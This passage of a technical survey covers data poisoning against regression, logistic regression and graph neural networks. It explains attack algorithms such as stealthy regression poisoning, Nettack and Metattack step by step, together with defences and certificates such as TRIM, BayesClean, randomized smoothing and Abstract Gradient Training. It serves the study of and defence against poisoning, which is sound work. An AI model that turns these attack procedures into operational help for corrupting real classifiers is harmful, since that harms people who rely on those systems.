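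In the one-parameter example without regularisation, the best poison point with y = −3 produced w = −0.34 and a validation loss of 1.79. A learner that adds a penalty λw² to the training loss and retunes λ on the clean validation point responds to this poison by making λ very large, which shrinks w towards zero and brings the validation loss down to 1. No position of the poison point can push the loss above 1 against this learner. Computing the attack for λ = 0 therefore overstates the validation loss by 79%.

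Carnerero-Cano and colleagues put both responses into the problem. The attacker chooses the features of the poison points to maximise the loss on the victim's validation set, while the victim chooses λ to minimise it:

min over λ, max over poison, of L(validation, θ*(poison, λ))

The method unrolled the training to obtain gradients for the poison and λ, then updated the poison by gradient ascent and λ by gradient descent. This finds a saddle point at best, so a stronger attack may exist.

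The experiments used logistic regression on three two-class image problems: handwritten 0s and 8s, T-shirts and pullovers, and the dog and fish features. Each run had 512 training points, 171 validation points and up to 85 poison points, and results were averaged over ten random splits. When λ was very small, or was chosen by cross-validation on clean data, the test error rose sharply with the amount of poison. A very large λ kept the error almost constant, but the model underfitted and did noticeably worse when there was no attack. The retuned learner matched the clean-tuned one when there was no poison, and under heavy poisoning its error levelled off near that of the heavily regularised model. The λ it chose grew with the amount of poison on all three problems.

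They repeated the experiment with a neural network of 266,433 parameters on the dog and fish features, giving each layer its own λ. With little regularisation, the test error rose to 12% at the largest budget, which they count as 16.6% poison. With each λ retuned, the error rose moderately and stopped rising at about 10% poison. λ increased faster in the last two layers than in the first, which suggests that the attack acted mainly on the later layers.

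Koh and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where stronger regularisation often made the attack more damaging. The two results are compatible because regularisation helps when the poison makes the parameters too large or gives them the wrong sign, and hurts when the poison makes them too small. In the one-parameter example, the poison point (1, −3) lowers w from 1 to 1/3. A penalty with λ = 1 lowers it further, to 2/7, and the validation loss rises from 0.44 to 0.51. A learner with reliable validation data can tell which case applies.

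The main weakness of the defence is its reliance on trusted validation data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that the victim has a small set of points the attacker cannot alter, because a company may be able to vouch for a few of its sources. If the attacker can also poison this set, tuning on it may make the model worse.

### Trimming, and attacks that try to look normal

Jagielski and colleagues' defence, TRIM, repeatedly refits a regression model to the points that fit it best. The simplest regression, which predicts a single number, the average of the training values, shows how TRIM works and how it fails. In this example, the clean values are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, which average 4.5. The attacker adds two values. The victim knows that two were added, so it starts by averaging all ten values and keeps the eight closest to that average.

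| values added | average without a defence | average after trimming | values trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 23.6 | 4.5 | 100 and 100 |
| 8 and 8 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 1 and 2 |

Trimming removes all the poison in the crude attack. In the second row, the poison resembles ordinary high values and shifts the fit just enough to make the clean values 1 and 2 look like outliers. TRIM discards those clean values, and the result is further from 4.5 than it would have been without trimming.

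*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports the same effect on real data, where some defences left the model worse off than an unprotected one. The attacker tries to maximise the model's error and minimise the risk of detection, and can give more weight to either objective. Detection risk is a soft constraint, so the attacker may accept a somewhat higher risk for a large increase in error. Since error and detection risk have different units, the method normalises them before combining them.

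This attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and computes the poison against an unprotected model. The poison still works on a defended model because defences against regression attacks mostly look for points that the model fits badly, and the attacker avoids creating such points.

Stealth makes each poison point less effective, so the attacker needs more of them. The experiments therefore go up to 45% poison, compared with 3% in Koh and colleagues' attacks. The argument for such a large share is that factories often buy their sensors from a few suppliers, so one vulnerability can give an attacker control of many devices with little extra effort.

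The same work proposes a defence called BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives every prediction a margin of uncertainty, and rejects points according to where they fall within that margin. An error that would be suspicious where the margin is narrow may be unremarkable where sparse or noisy data make it wide. Unlike most earlier defences, BayesClean does not need an estimate of how many points are poisoned. It improved on those defences when the attack was stealthy and the number of poison points was substantial.

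### How close the known attacks come to the worst case

Gradient ascent can miss the worst attack, so a defender who wants to show that a learner is safe needs an upper bound on the damage. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound is easy to compute but includes the loss on the poisoned points. In November 2026, Costa and colleagues instead tried to solve the original problem exactly for logistic regression, using the general-purpose solver SCIP.

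Such a solver works by branch and bound. It replaces each non-convex part of the problem with a convex region that contains it, and the solution to this easier problem is an upper bound. It then splits the range of a variable in two, computes a tighter bound for each half, and repeats until the upper bound meets the best attack found. The time this takes depends on the number of non-convex parts and how tightly the solver can enclose them.

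For logistic regression, let s be −1 for points of the positive class and +1 for the others, and let z = s(w·x) be the model's score in favour of the wrong label. Training reaches its optimum when

Σ sᵢ aᵢ xᵢ + 2λw = 0, with aᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ))

where the sum includes both clean and poison points and aᵢ is again the probability of the wrong label. The formula for aᵢ is a curved, non-convex constraint, and there is one for every data point.

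Costa and colleagues removed these constraints with a tool from convex analysis, the convex conjugate. For any z and any a between 0 and 1,

log(1 + eᶻ) + a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) − az ≥ 0

and the left-hand side, called the gap, is zero only if a = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0, for example, the gap is 0 for a = 0.5 and 0.37 for a = 0.9. Now let the aᵢ be free variables. Multiplying the optimality condition by w gives Σ aᵢzᵢ + 2λ‖w‖² = 0, so the sum of all the gaps equals

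Σ [ log(1 + e^(zᵢ)) + aᵢ log aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) log(1 − aᵢ) ] + 2λ‖w‖²

This expression is convex. No gap can be negative, so requiring the expression to be at most zero forces every gap to be zero, which gives every aᵢ its correct value. This single convex inequality replaces all the curved constraints.

The optimality condition still contains products of aᵢ and the unknown features of the poison points. Treating each product h = a·x as a variable makes the condition linear. The only non-convex part left is one equation per poison point, az = s(w·h), which involves only products of two bounded variables, and solvers have a standard way to enclose these.

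The experiments covered eight data sets, with 64 to 1,380 training points and at most 57 features, and budgets of 5% to 20% poison. Each run had an hour. These are results for five of the data sets, where the loss is the total over the clean training points:

| data set | training points | loss from best attack, 5% poison | upper bound, 5% poison | gap, 5% poison | gap, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
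| glass fragments | 64 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 9% | 28% |
| breast tumours | 205 | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62% | 70% |
| stock market direction | 375 | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4% | 16% |
| banknotes | 412 | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18% | 26% |
| spam | 1,380 | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6% | 12% |

A gap of 18% means no attack within the budget can produce a loss more than 18% above that of the best attack found. Across all data sets and budgets, the gaps ranged from 4.2% to 78.3%. None of the 128 runs, including those with the older formulation, proved an attack optimal. The bounds also have a small numerical caveat. The solver cannot evaluate logarithms of numbers very close to zero, so Costa and colleagues had to exclude values of a within 10⁻⁸ of 0 or 1.

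The small gaps are less impressive than they look. A model with all its coefficients at zero gives every point a probability of one half and a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The trained model must do at least as well on the poisoned data, so the clean loss cannot exceed about 0.693 times the total number of points. For the stock market data, this simple bound is 273.1, and an hour of computation lowered it only to 272.9. The clean model predicts the direction of the market correctly 51% of the time, so an attacker can do little further damage. With the older formulation, the solver never improved on the simple bound, but with the new one it did so for every data set and shrank the gap by a median factor of 1.6.

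A limit on the loss also limits the number of errors, but only weakly. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 0.693, so the bound of 73.8 for the tumour data allows up to 106 errors among the 205 training points. The attack that Costa and colleagues found by local search lowered test accuracy on these data by 1.4 percentage points. These results show only that the true worst case lies somewhere between the two.

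The poison points are the obstacle. Extra computation narrowed the possible range of the model's coefficients to between 18% and 67% of its former width, but the range of a for the poison points stayed at essentially 0 to 1. Exact methods have had similar trouble in regression. Costa and colleagues report that a 2025 attack by Guedes-Ayala and colleagues on ridge regression with categorical features found provably optimal solutions only on toy examples.

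### Certificates for a single prediction

A defender who cannot bound the total damage may still be able to prove that an individual prediction is safe. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes such a defense against label flipping. The defender trains many classifiers, each on a copy of the training data with labels flipped at random, and has them vote. The larger the winning margin, the more malicious flips the prediction can withstand.

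Suppose there are two classes, the defender flips each label with probability 0.4, and 75% of the classifiers vote for one class. If an attacker flips one label beforehand, any particular set of noisy labels becomes at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as before, so the other class's share of the vote can grow from 25% to at most 37.5%. The same calculation for three flips gives at most 49.5%, so the prediction is guaranteed to survive three flips but not four. The drawback is that every classifier learns from labels of which 40% are wrong.

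Another approach divides the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A poison point can then corrupt only one model. If 70 of 100 models vote for a class, the attacker needs at least 20 poison points to remove its majority. However, each model has only a hundredth of the data, and the defender has to train all 100.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify an ordinary model and its training procedure, without noise or voting. The attacker may slightly alter a limited number of training points or replace them with anything. After each training step, the method tracks all the parameter values that training could have reached under any such attack. If every model in the final set makes the same prediction, no attack within the budget can change it. The method follows the steps of training, as unrolling does, so it applies to neural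 networks, unlike Costa and colleagues' formulation.

The exact set of reachable parameters soon becomes too complicated to store, so the method encloses it in a simpler one. The fastest version keeps one interval for each parameter. This is safe, but the intervals can become far too wide. Take the learner from the section on unrolling, which starts at w = 0 and updates w by

w ← w − 0.05 (6w − 5 − y)

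and let the attacker choose y between −3 and 1.

| training steps | values of w the attacker can actually produce | interval computed step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.17 to 0.51 | 0.11 to 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.28 to 0.83 | −0.35 to 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.32 to 0.97 | −3.61 to 4.91 |

After ten steps, the worst validation loss the attacker can cause is 0.46, but the interval allows a loss of 21. To find the lower end of the next interval, the method subtracts the largest possible gradient from the smallest possible w. These two values cannot occur together, because the gradient is largest when w is large, but the method misses this by using separate intervals for w and the gradient. Each step therefore multiplies the interval's width by 1.3, whereas real training multiplies differences in w by 0.7.

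Sosnin and colleagues also use polytopes (regions with flat faces), which can represent such connections between parameters, and mixed-integer constraints, which give even tighter bounds. At every training step, polytopes require solving a set of convex problems and mixed-integer constraints require solving NP-hard ones, so the defender again has to choose between a tight bound and one that takes less computation.

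All versions assume that the attack leaves the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the training settings unchanged. Sosnin and colleagues write that the method could relax these assumptions, but that this would require more computation and loosen the bounds. The current certificate therefore does not cover a learner that retunes its regularisation in response to poison, as the learners in Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments did.

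## Treating the graph as a hyperparameter, 2018 to 2019

The attacks described so far changed training examples that had no connection to one another. In 2018 researchers began to poison graphs, where the connections are part of the data. A graph consists of nodes, such as scientific papers or users of a social network, and edges that join pairs of nodes, such as citations or friendships. An attacker can harm a model trained on a graph by adding and deleting edges, without changing any label or feature.

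### Classifying the nodes of a graph

In node classification, the learner has a single graph and the labels of a few nodes, and must predict the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used several citation networks, including Cora, which has 2,708 papers on seven topics. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 words it contains. Training used the labels of only 20 papers per topic, about 5% of the total. The citations help because papers tend to cite others on the same topic, which is called homophily.

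The adjacency matrix A (a letter that stood for the attacker's objective in earlier formulas) stores the edges. It has a row and a column for every node, and its entry a for a pair of nodes is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not. An undirected edge appears twice, once in each node's row.

A graph convolutional network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling's version has two layers:

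Z = softmax( Â · ReLU(Â X W₁) · W₂ )

Here X contains the features, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights that training adjusts. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the final scores into a probability for each class. Multiplying by Â mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. The entry of Â for two linked nodes u and v is 1/√(d_u d_v), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one, because each node also counts as its own neighbour. Each layer mixes in features from one step further away, so a node's prediction depends on every node within two steps.

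Using the graph's edges can greatly improve accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that a two-layer network reached 56% accuracy without the graph and 80% with it.

### Why graphs lend themselves to poisoning

In node classification, unlike in most learning problems, the test inputs are available during training. The model trains on the features and edges of the unlabelled nodes, but not on their labels. This is called transductive learning. An attacker who changes the edges around a test node therefore also changes the training data. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that evasion attacks, which assume a model with fixed weights, are unrealistic here because the victim trains on the manipulated graph.

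The prediction for one node also depends on other nodes, so a fraudster who has hijacked a few accounts can alter the prediction for another account without changing that account's features or edges. It was unclear at first whether this dependence would favour the attacker, because pooling information from several nodes might make predictions more stable or might spread the damage from one node to many.

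The attacker does not need to control labels, a requirement that Biggio and colleagues had considered an important practical limitation of their 2012 attack. Anyone who can create links can add edges to the graph, as spammers already do when they create fake followers.

The main difficulty is that an edge, like a class label, cannot change by a small amount, and there are too many combinations of flips to try them all. Cora-ML, a version of the Cora network with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes. An attacker who may change 5% of the edges can flip 399 of these pairs, and the number of ways to choose them has more than 1,700 digits.

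### Nettack and the fixed surrogate

Zügner and colleagues' attack, Nettack, aims to make the model misclassify one chosen node. The attacker wants to maximise

(largest ln Z over the wrong classes) − ln Z for the correct class

at that node, using the weights the victim would learn from the changed graph. This is a bilevel problem, but Nettack does not solve it as one. The attacker trains a surrogate once, on the clean graph, and then keeps its weights fixed.

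The surrogate is a graph convolutional network without the ReLU. The two weight matrices then merge into one, and the model becomes

Z = softmax(Â² X W)

*Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that in many applications, removing the nonlinear steps did not reduce accuracy.

With W fixed, XW is constant, and flipping an edge affects the target's scores only through the target's row of Â². Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of this row in constant time, so the attacker can calculate exactly how each candidate flip would affect the surrogate. The attacker makes whichever edge flip or feature change does the most damage, and repeats until the budget runs out.

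Nettack also restricts the attacker to changes that are hard to notice. People can't compare two graphs with thousands of nodes by eye, as they can two images, so Zügner and colleagues used statistics. The number of edges per node often follows a power law, with many poorly connected nodes and a few well connected ones. Nettack allows an edge flip only if a statistical test finds almost no difference between the old and new distributions. The threshold is so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. Another rule allows the attacker to add a word to a paper only if it often appears alongside words the paper already contains. Without this rule, the attack added conspicuous words, such as "david" for papers on neural networks.

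In the experiments, the attacker could make two more changes than the target node had edges. On Cora-ML, a graph convolutional network classified 90% of the targets correctly before the attack and 1% after retraining on the poisoned graph. When the attacker could change only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, the network still classified 67% of the targets correctly. Attacks that changed the target directly remained effective when the attacker saw only the tenth of the graph closest to it.

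This budget is tiny relative to the graph but large relative to the target, since a paper with three citation links can receive five new ones. As targets, Zügner and colleagues chose the 10 nodes with the most confident correct predictions, the 10 with the least confident correct predictions, and 20 at random. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) say in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that this method inflates success rates by including too few well-connected nodes.

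Nettack outperformed an attack that chose edges by their gradients. On PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, 6% of the targets were still classified correctly after Nettack, compared with 41% after the gradient attack. Zügner and colleagues found that gradients often differed considerably from the true effect of flipping an edge, and sometimes had the opposite sign. Another early attack, in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), used reinforcement learning and needed only the victim's predicted labels.

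### Poisoning node embeddings

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, attacked DeepWalk, which learns from a graph without using labels. DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph and gives each node a short list of numbers, called an embedding, so that nodes that appear close together in the walks have similar embeddings. Users then train an ordinary classifier on the embeddings or use them to predict missing edges. The attacker wants to make the best embedding that can be learned from the poisoned graph as poor as possible.

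An attacker cannot differentiate through the random walks, because sampling them is not a smooth operation. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided the walks with an earlier result, which shows that DeepWalk in effect approximates a certain matrix, computed from the graph, with a simpler one. If the embedding has K dimensions, the best approximation keeps the K largest singular values of the matrix, which measure its strongest patterns, and discards the rest. The loss that remains is

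√(σ²_{K+1} + σ²_{K+2} + …)

where the σ are the discarded singular values. The inner problem has disappeared, since this formula gives the loss at the optimum directly.

The attacker still has to know how each flip would change these values, and recomputing them for every pair of nodes would take too long. Perturbation theory, which estimates how the solution to a problem responds to a small change in it, provides a shortcut. The singular values depend on a set of eigenvalues λ of the graph, each with an eigenvector u that has one entry per node. Flipping the edge between nodes i and j changes an eigenvalue by approximately

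Δλ = ±(2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²))

with a plus sign for adding the edge and a minus sign for deleting it. The attacker calculates the eigenvectors once, scores a large sample of possible flips, and makes the highest-scoring ones.

For 20,000 random edge flips in the Cora graph, the losses estimated in this way had a correlation of 0.90 with the true losses. A gradient-based estimate had a correlation of only 0.11, further evidence that gradients can poorly predict the effect of adding or deleting a whole edge. Adding 6% more edges to PolBlogs lowered the performance of a classifier trained on the embeddings by more than 23%. The attack did less damage to the citation networks. Deleting 6.3% of Cora's edges lowered the classification score by about 5% for DeepWalk and 2% for a graph convolutional network, which the attack was not designed for. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding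 Methods* (2018) developed a similar attack on the prediction of missing edges, and its poison also transferred between embedding methods.

This approach requires a formula for the result of training. A graph convolutional network has no such formula, so an attacker who wants to account for its training has to follow the training process.

### Metattack's nested problem

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, did this by unrolling, the method Muñoz-González and colleagues had used in 2017. Their attack, now known as Metattack, is indiscriminate. It aims to raise the error on all unlabelled nodes, whereas earlier attacks on node classifiers each targeted a single node. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter of training and computes the gradient of the loss after training with respect to every entry. In the notation used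 here, the attacker's problem is

maximise L_attack(A, θ*(A)) over all allowed graphs A

where θ*(A) minimises L_train(A, θ)

The training loss covers only the labelled nodes. The attacker wants L_attack to be the loss on the unlabelled nodes, but does not know their labels. Zügner and Günnemann offer two substitutes.

The first substitute is the training loss. The argument for it is that a model that cannot fit its own training nodes will probably do badly on others too. But an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still fail on new nodes, and this substitute would miss that failure.

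For the second, the attacker trains a surrogate on the clean graph and treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as their true labels. L_attack is then the loss on those nodes, computed with these predicted labels. In the inner problem, the surrogate still learns only from the real labels.

The attacker does not know the victim's architecture or weights, but in the main experiments knows the whole graph, all the features and the labels of the training nodes. The surrogate is again softmax(Â²XW). For a fixed graph, this is logistic regression on features averaged twice over the neighbourhood, so its training loss is convex in W. Implicit differentiation would still be awkward because it needs a minimum, which the loss may not have. Cora-ML has 281 labelled nodes and 2,879 features, so the surrogate can probably fit every label perfectly, and without regularisation the loss then keeps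 falling as the weights grow. Unrolling avoids this problem because it needs only a fixed number of training steps.

### From the meta-gradient to a flipped edge

The attack runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and record its guesses for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Draw new random weights and train the surrogate for 100 steps on the current graph.
3. Compute L_attack and differentiate it back through all 100 steps to get a gradient for every pair of nodes.
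4. Turn the gradients into scores and flip the allowed pair with the highest score.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the budget is used up.

The gradient in step 3 is the hypergradient, which graph papers call the meta-gradient. Its direct term, ∂L_attack/∂A, was zero when the attacker measured damage on a separate validation set, but it is nonzero here because the trained model uses the graph again to make predictions. The other term comes from the graph's effect on the learned weights, and the attacker computes it by unrolling training. In the experiments, Zügner and Günnemann used gradient descent with momentum.

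To compute these derivatives, the attacker treats the entries of A as continuous. Each actual change still adds or removes a whole edge, because following the gradient in small steps would fill the matrix with fractional edges, and the result could not pass for a real graph.

The score for a pair of nodes is

score = meta-gradient × (1 − 2a)

For a missing edge, a is 0 and the score equals the gradient. For an existing edge, a is 1 and the sign reverses, because the only possible change is to lower a from 1 to 0. Three pairs illustrate the rule:

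| edge at present | meta-gradient | score | effect of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing | 0.8 | 0.8 | adding the edge should raise the loss |
| present | −1.1 | 1.1 | deleting the edge should raise the loss |
| present | 0.9 | −0.9 | deleting the edge should lower the loss |

The attacker deletes the second edge. The third edge has a large positive gradient, but the attacker cannot use it because the edge is already there. (The signs here follow the paper's Algorithm 1, in which the attacker raises the loss. The main text defines the attacker's loss with the opposite sign but still chooses the highest score, which would improve the model.)

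A flip must keep the total number of changes within the budget, must not remove a node's last edge, and must leave a distribution of edges per node that passes the same test as in Nettack. On Citeseer, another citation network, dropping the test barely strengthened the attack. The test covers only the number of edges per node, so an attack that passes it can still be visible in other properties of the graph. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) ran Metattack on Cora and found that changing 25% of the edges lowered the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, from 0.24 to 0.19.

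Each flip requires a fresh round of training, so a 5% attack on Cora-ML takes 399 rounds, or about 40,000 training steps. The search greedily picks the best single flip each time, so it can miss pairs of flips that do harm only in combination.

Metattack also brings back the gradients that Nettack had avoided. Nettack can calculate the exact effect of a flip because it assumes that the weights stay the same. Accounting for retraining exactly would require training a separate model for each of the 3.9 million pairs before every flip, so Metattack estimates the effect from gradients. The estimate is least reliable for nodes with few edges. Suppose a node and its neighbours, d nodes in total, all have the feature value 1, and the attacker adds an edge of strength a to a node with the value −1. The average becomes (d − a)/(d + a). Its slope at a = 0 is −2/d, but adding the whole edge (a = 1)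 changes the average by −2/(d + 1). The gradient therefore overstates the change by a factor of two for d = 1, but by only 10% for d = 10.

### Approximations that need less memory

Metattack needs memory on the order of N² + Tp for N nodes, T training steps and p weights. The N² term is for the gradient, which has an entry for every pair of nodes, and the Tp term is for the weights, which Metattack stores at every step.

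The simplest approximation treats the final weights as constants, which leaves only the direct term ∂L_attack/∂A. This ignores how the graph affects training.

Zügner and Günnemann's own approximation keeps some information about training. At every step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the graph, treating the current weights as constants, and adds up the results:

Σ over steps t of [ λ ∂L_train/∂A + (1 − λ) ∂L_self/∂A ]

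L_self is the loss on the guessed labels, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The sum shows which edges tended to raise the loss over the course of training. Computing it requires no second derivatives, and the attacker can discard each set of weights after use, so memory use falls to about N².

On Cora-ML, a surrogate with one weight matrix has 2,879 × 7 = 20,153 weights, so storing them for 100 training steps takes about 2 million numbers. The gradient matrix has 7.9 million. By this count, the approximation saves about a fifth of the memory, since it does not shrink the gradient matrix. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that their attacks could handle graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. At that size, one copy of the gradient matrix takes 1.6 gigabytes, and a graph with ten times as many nodes would need a hundred times as much.

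### The damage from 5% of the edges

Zügner and Günnemann tested the attacks on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, with 10% of the nodes labelled. They repeated each attack on five random splits and trained every victim ten times per attack. These are the error rates, in per cent, of a graph convolutional network after changes to 5% of the edges:

| attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
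| none | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| random flips, using the true labels | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| gradient that ignores training | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| approximation, training labels | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| approximation, both losses | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Metattack, training labels | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Metattack, guessed labels | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Metattack, true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

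The random attack uses every node's true class to delete edges within classes and add edges between them. Metattack with guessed labels did much more damage on all three graphs with less information. The gradient that ignores training was almost useless, which is strong evidence that the inner problem matters here. The cheaper approximations recovered much of the effect in some cases, but none worked well on all three graphs.

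Knowing the true labels of the unlabelled nodes did not consistently help the attacker. On Cora-ML, the attack did less damage with true labels than with guessed ones, so the quality of the guesses was not its main limit. Longer unrolling did not always help either. With 10 steps instead of 100, Metattack raised the error on Cora-ML to 29.7%, although it was weaker on the other two graphs.

The attack did much more damage with a larger budget. Changing 1% of the edges had almost no effect on the citation networks, raising the error on Cora-ML only to 17.0%. Changing 10% raised it to 34.5%. On PubMed, a citation network with nearly 20,000 papers, Zügner and Günnemann used the approximation with guessed labels. Changing 5% of the edges raised the error there only from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for random flips.

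On Citeseer, a graph convolutional network trained on the poisoned graph was less accurate than logistic regression trained on the papers' words alone. On the clean graph, using the citations had improved accuracy.

Jin and colleagues later reran Metattack with their own software, on slightly different versions of the graphs. Their accuracies for a graph convolutional network, in per cent, were:

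| edges changed | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.1 | 74.5 | 95.8 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| 10% | 65.6 | 64.0 | 72.1 |
| 15% | 54.9 | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| 20% | 48.7 | 50.6 | 62.3 |
| 25% | 38.4 | 44.3 | 53.0 |

At a 5% budget, the loss of accuracy was similar to the original result on Cora, smaller on Citeseer (1.9 percentage points, compared with 6.1), and larger on PolBlogs. Metattack's effect is therefore reproducible, but its size at small budgets depends on the graph and the set-up.

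Metattack succeeded on neural networks, where the 2017 attack had largely failed. This may be partly because Metattack was tested on small networks with few labelled examples. The attacker could also add links to any node in the graph, including all the labelled ones, and few real attackers have that much access.

### Transfer and partial knowledge

All the victims in these experiments differed from the surrogate, so every result involves some transfer. The graph convolutional network closely resembles the surrogate, but Zügner and Günnemann also tried two less similar models. One was a Column Network, another type of graph neural network, whose error after 5% changes rose from 17.3% to 20.3% on Cora-ML and from 7.6% to 17.9% on PolBlogs.

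Metattack also raised the error of a classifier trained on DeepWalk embeddings from 5.3% to 59.0% on PolBlogs, which is worse than guessing between the two classes. On Cora-ML the error rose from 20.3% to 28.1%, but on Citeseer it did not change. Nettack, applied to one randomly chosen node after another, raised the error on Citeseer from 34.8% to 41.2%, but it was too slow to finish on the other two graphs within three days.

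In another experiment, the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes, computed the changes on this part, and applied them to the full graph. With 10% changes, the error of the graph convolutional network on Cora-ML rose to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% for an attacker who knew the whole graph. On Citeseer the error was 28.7%, about the same as without an attack. The approximate version of the attack raised it to 30.9%. Partial knowledge limited this attack much more than it had limited Nettack, whose attacker needs to know only the surroundings of one node.

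### Clean weights on a poisoned graph

A poisoned graph can do harm in two ways. It can lead training to bad weights, and it can distort the averages the trained model uses for its predictions. To separate the two, Zügner and Günnemann trained one network on the clean Cora-ML graph and one on a version with 25% of its edges changed, and then tested both networks on both graphs:

| | weights from the clean graph | weights from the poisoned graph |
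|---|---|---|
| tested on the clean graph | 85% | 52% |
| tested on the poisoned graph | 83% | 49% |

Nearly all the damage comes through the weights. Weights trained on the clean graph lose only two percentage points of accuracy when applied to the poisoned graph. Weights trained on the poisoned graph reach 52% even on the clean graph, so restoring the original edges after training would barely help the victim.

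A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each node has one feature, +1 or −1, which is also its class. The model multiplies the average feature of a node and its neighbours by a weight w and predicts the sign of the result. One node of each class is labelled, and every node has one neighbour, which belongs to the same class. Each node's average then equals its class, so least squares gives w = 1 and every prediction is correct.

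The attacker now links each labelled node to three unlabelled nodes of the other class, using six different nodes in all. The average for the positive labelled node becomes (1 + 1 − 3)/5 = −1/5, and the average for the negative one becomes +1/5. Fitting the two labels now requires w = −5. An unlabelled node that received a new edge still has an average with the correct sign, ±1/3, and the other unlabelled nodes are unaffected. On both the original and the poisoned graph, the model therefore classifies every unlabelled node correctly with the old weight and incorrectly with the new one.

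This also explains why the gradient that ignores training did so badly. It measures only how an edge changes predictions when the weights are fixed, and that effect accounted for two of the 36 percentage points lost. The test does not show that graph models resist evasion in general, because Metattack chose these edges for their effect after retraining. Nettack, which chose edges for their effect on a fixed model, also succeeded when the victim's weights stayed fixed.

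### Which edges the attack changes

On Cora-ML, about 80% of Metattack's changes were insertions:

| | nodes of the same class | nodes of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| edges deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

Most of the changes weaken homophily by adding edges between nodes of different classes or removing edges between nodes of the same class. Jin and colleagues also found that most of the added edges joined papers with few words in common, which later defences used to detect those edges.

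The share of insertions depends on the graph and the budget. In Jin and colleagues' runs on Cora, 89% of the changes were insertions at a budget of 5% and 77% at a budget of 25%. On PolBlogs, which has far more edges per node to delete, the share fell from 88% to 60%.

Weakening homophily cannot be the whole explanation, because every change in the random attack also weakens it, and that attack did far less damage. Zügner and Günnemann compared the added edges with ordinary ones in other respects, including how many edges their nodes had and how far apart the nodes had been before. They found only slight differences and left open why the added edges were so harmful. Later work took up this question. In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, for example, Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) argued that attacks based on meta-gradients are biased.

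## Graph poisoning after Metattack, 2019 to 2026

Metattack changes one edge at a time, stores a number for every pair of nodes, and ranks candidate edges by a gradient, which can be a poor estimate of the effect of adding or removing an edge. Researchers later designed attacks to address each of these weaknesses. Meanwhile, defenders studied which edges the attacks changed and built filters to remove them. From 2025, some also tried to prove that no attack of a given size could succeed.

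### Choosing all the edges together

In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) replaced the yes-or-no choice for each pair of nodes with a number p between 0 and 1, the probability that the attacker flips the pair. The probabilities can add up to at most the budget. The attacker can follow the gradient for all pairs at once and drop a pair that looked promising earlier.

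In projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient step usually exceeds the budget. The attacker then finds the closest permitted values by subtracting the same number μ from every entry, setting any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. If the budget is two flips and a step produces 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, subtracting μ = 0.2 gives 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 2. After the last step, the attacker uses the final values as probabilities to draw 20 random sets of flips, discards those over budget, and keeps the most damaging.

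Xu and colleagues also built a version that retrains as it attacks. It alternates between 20 training steps for the network and one gradient step for the edges. These are the error rates, in per cent, after changes to 5% of the edges:

| attack | victim's weights | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | fixed | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| Metattack | fixed | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| PGD | fixed | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| Metattack | retrained | 29.6 | 39.7 |
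| PGD with retraining | retrained | 30.8 | 37.5 |

The comparison with fixed weights favours PGD, because Metattack chooses which edges to change by their effect after retraining. With retraining, each attack causes more error than the other on one graph. Xu and colleagues warn that their retrained weights may be poor, in which case some of the error comes from the training and not from the changed edges.

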